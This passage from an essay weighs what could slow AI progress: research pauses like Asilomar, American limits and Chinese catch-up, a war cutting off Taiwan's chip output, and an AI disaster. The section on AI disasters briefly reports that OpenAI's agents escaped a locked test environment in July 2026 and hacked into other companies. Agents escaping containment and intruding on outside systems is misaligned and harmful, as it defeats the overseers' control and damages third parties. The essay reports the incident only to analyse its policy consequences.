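Biologists have paused dangerous work without ending it. In 1974 Paul Berg and other scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most of the work resumed. By 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin. But far less money was at stake in 1974 than is at stake in AI now.

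The first argument against pacing is that delays to medical research would lead to deaths if AI is as useful as Amodei himself expects. Frey adds that nobody can write rules in advance for every harm, and that established companies may take control of barriers to new technology and keep them in place for a long time. China's Ming emperors kept their ban on private overseas trade for more than 150 years. A law that expired unless Congress renewed it would reduce the risk of barriers lasting too long, but it would also give companies an expiry date to wait for.

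### Would limits in one country move the work?

American limits on AI research would slow the most advanced work at first, because all three leading companies are American and cannot quickly move their data centres. Chinese companies could continue, and if they were six months behind and kept up their present pace, they would catch up by the end of a six-month American pause.

Chinese developers might take longer to catch up if American developers slowed down, because they would have less to copy. Anthropic has called for action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. If copying accounted for half of Chinese progress, catching up would take a year. Short American limits could therefore slow research worldwide, but long ones would probably move the lead to China unless the Chinese government accepted similar limits. Cardwell's law allows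 for innovation to continue under a new leader, but that outcome would be a failure for people who want to slow AI research for safety.

### The loss of Taiwan's chips

Rivalry between states can also end in war. Mokyr counts only 60 to 70 years between 1500 and 2000 without a major conflict in Europe. AI is most exposed to war in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there.

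An attack on Taiwan or a blockade of it would leave existing data centres running but cut off most new AI chips. The number of AI chips in use has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, which means adding 2.3 chips for every one already in use. If Taiwan made 90% of the new chips, losing them would cut growth in the first year from 230% to 23%, before subtracting chips that wore out. Companies could still improve their algorithms, but they would have far less new capacity for experiments.

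Recovery time would depend on what happened to the factories. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop production without damaging anything. Factories could resume work within months of the blockade ending, though they would lose many half-finished chips. A war that destroyed factories or scattered their engineers would do much more harm. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024, with help from experienced Taiwanese staff who might not be available after a war. In 2025, Nvidia's Arizona-made chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Replacing most of Taiwan's output would therefore probably take at least five years.

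Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States could make some of the missing chips, and American companies would still own most of the existing stock. Chinese companies might narrow the gap because they would have chips from factories at home, though less advanced ones. If the war spread to South Korea, everyone would also lose a main source of the memory that AI chips need. Unlike the ironworks that lost their market at Kaifeng, chipmakers would still have rich customers willing to pay for new factories.

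### A disaster caused by AI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A disaster that killed many people, or shut down a country's electricity or banks, could bring much longer restrictions. Most chips and published methods would survive, but companies could lose public trust, insurance and legal permission to use them.

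Nuclear power gives some idea of how long such a loss can last. Japan shut down all 54 of its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and had restarted only 14 by the end of 2025. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. China suspended approvals for new plants for about a year and a half, then built more reactors than any other country. However, an accident does not explain every slowdown. American reactor orders collapsed several years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

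AI research could likewise continue in countries that judged the risk acceptable or the military value too great to give up. It would be harder to contain than nuclear power, since people with downloaded models could keep modifying them on ordinary rented computers. Governments could more easily stop the training of new frontier models, which needs large data centres that inspectors can find.
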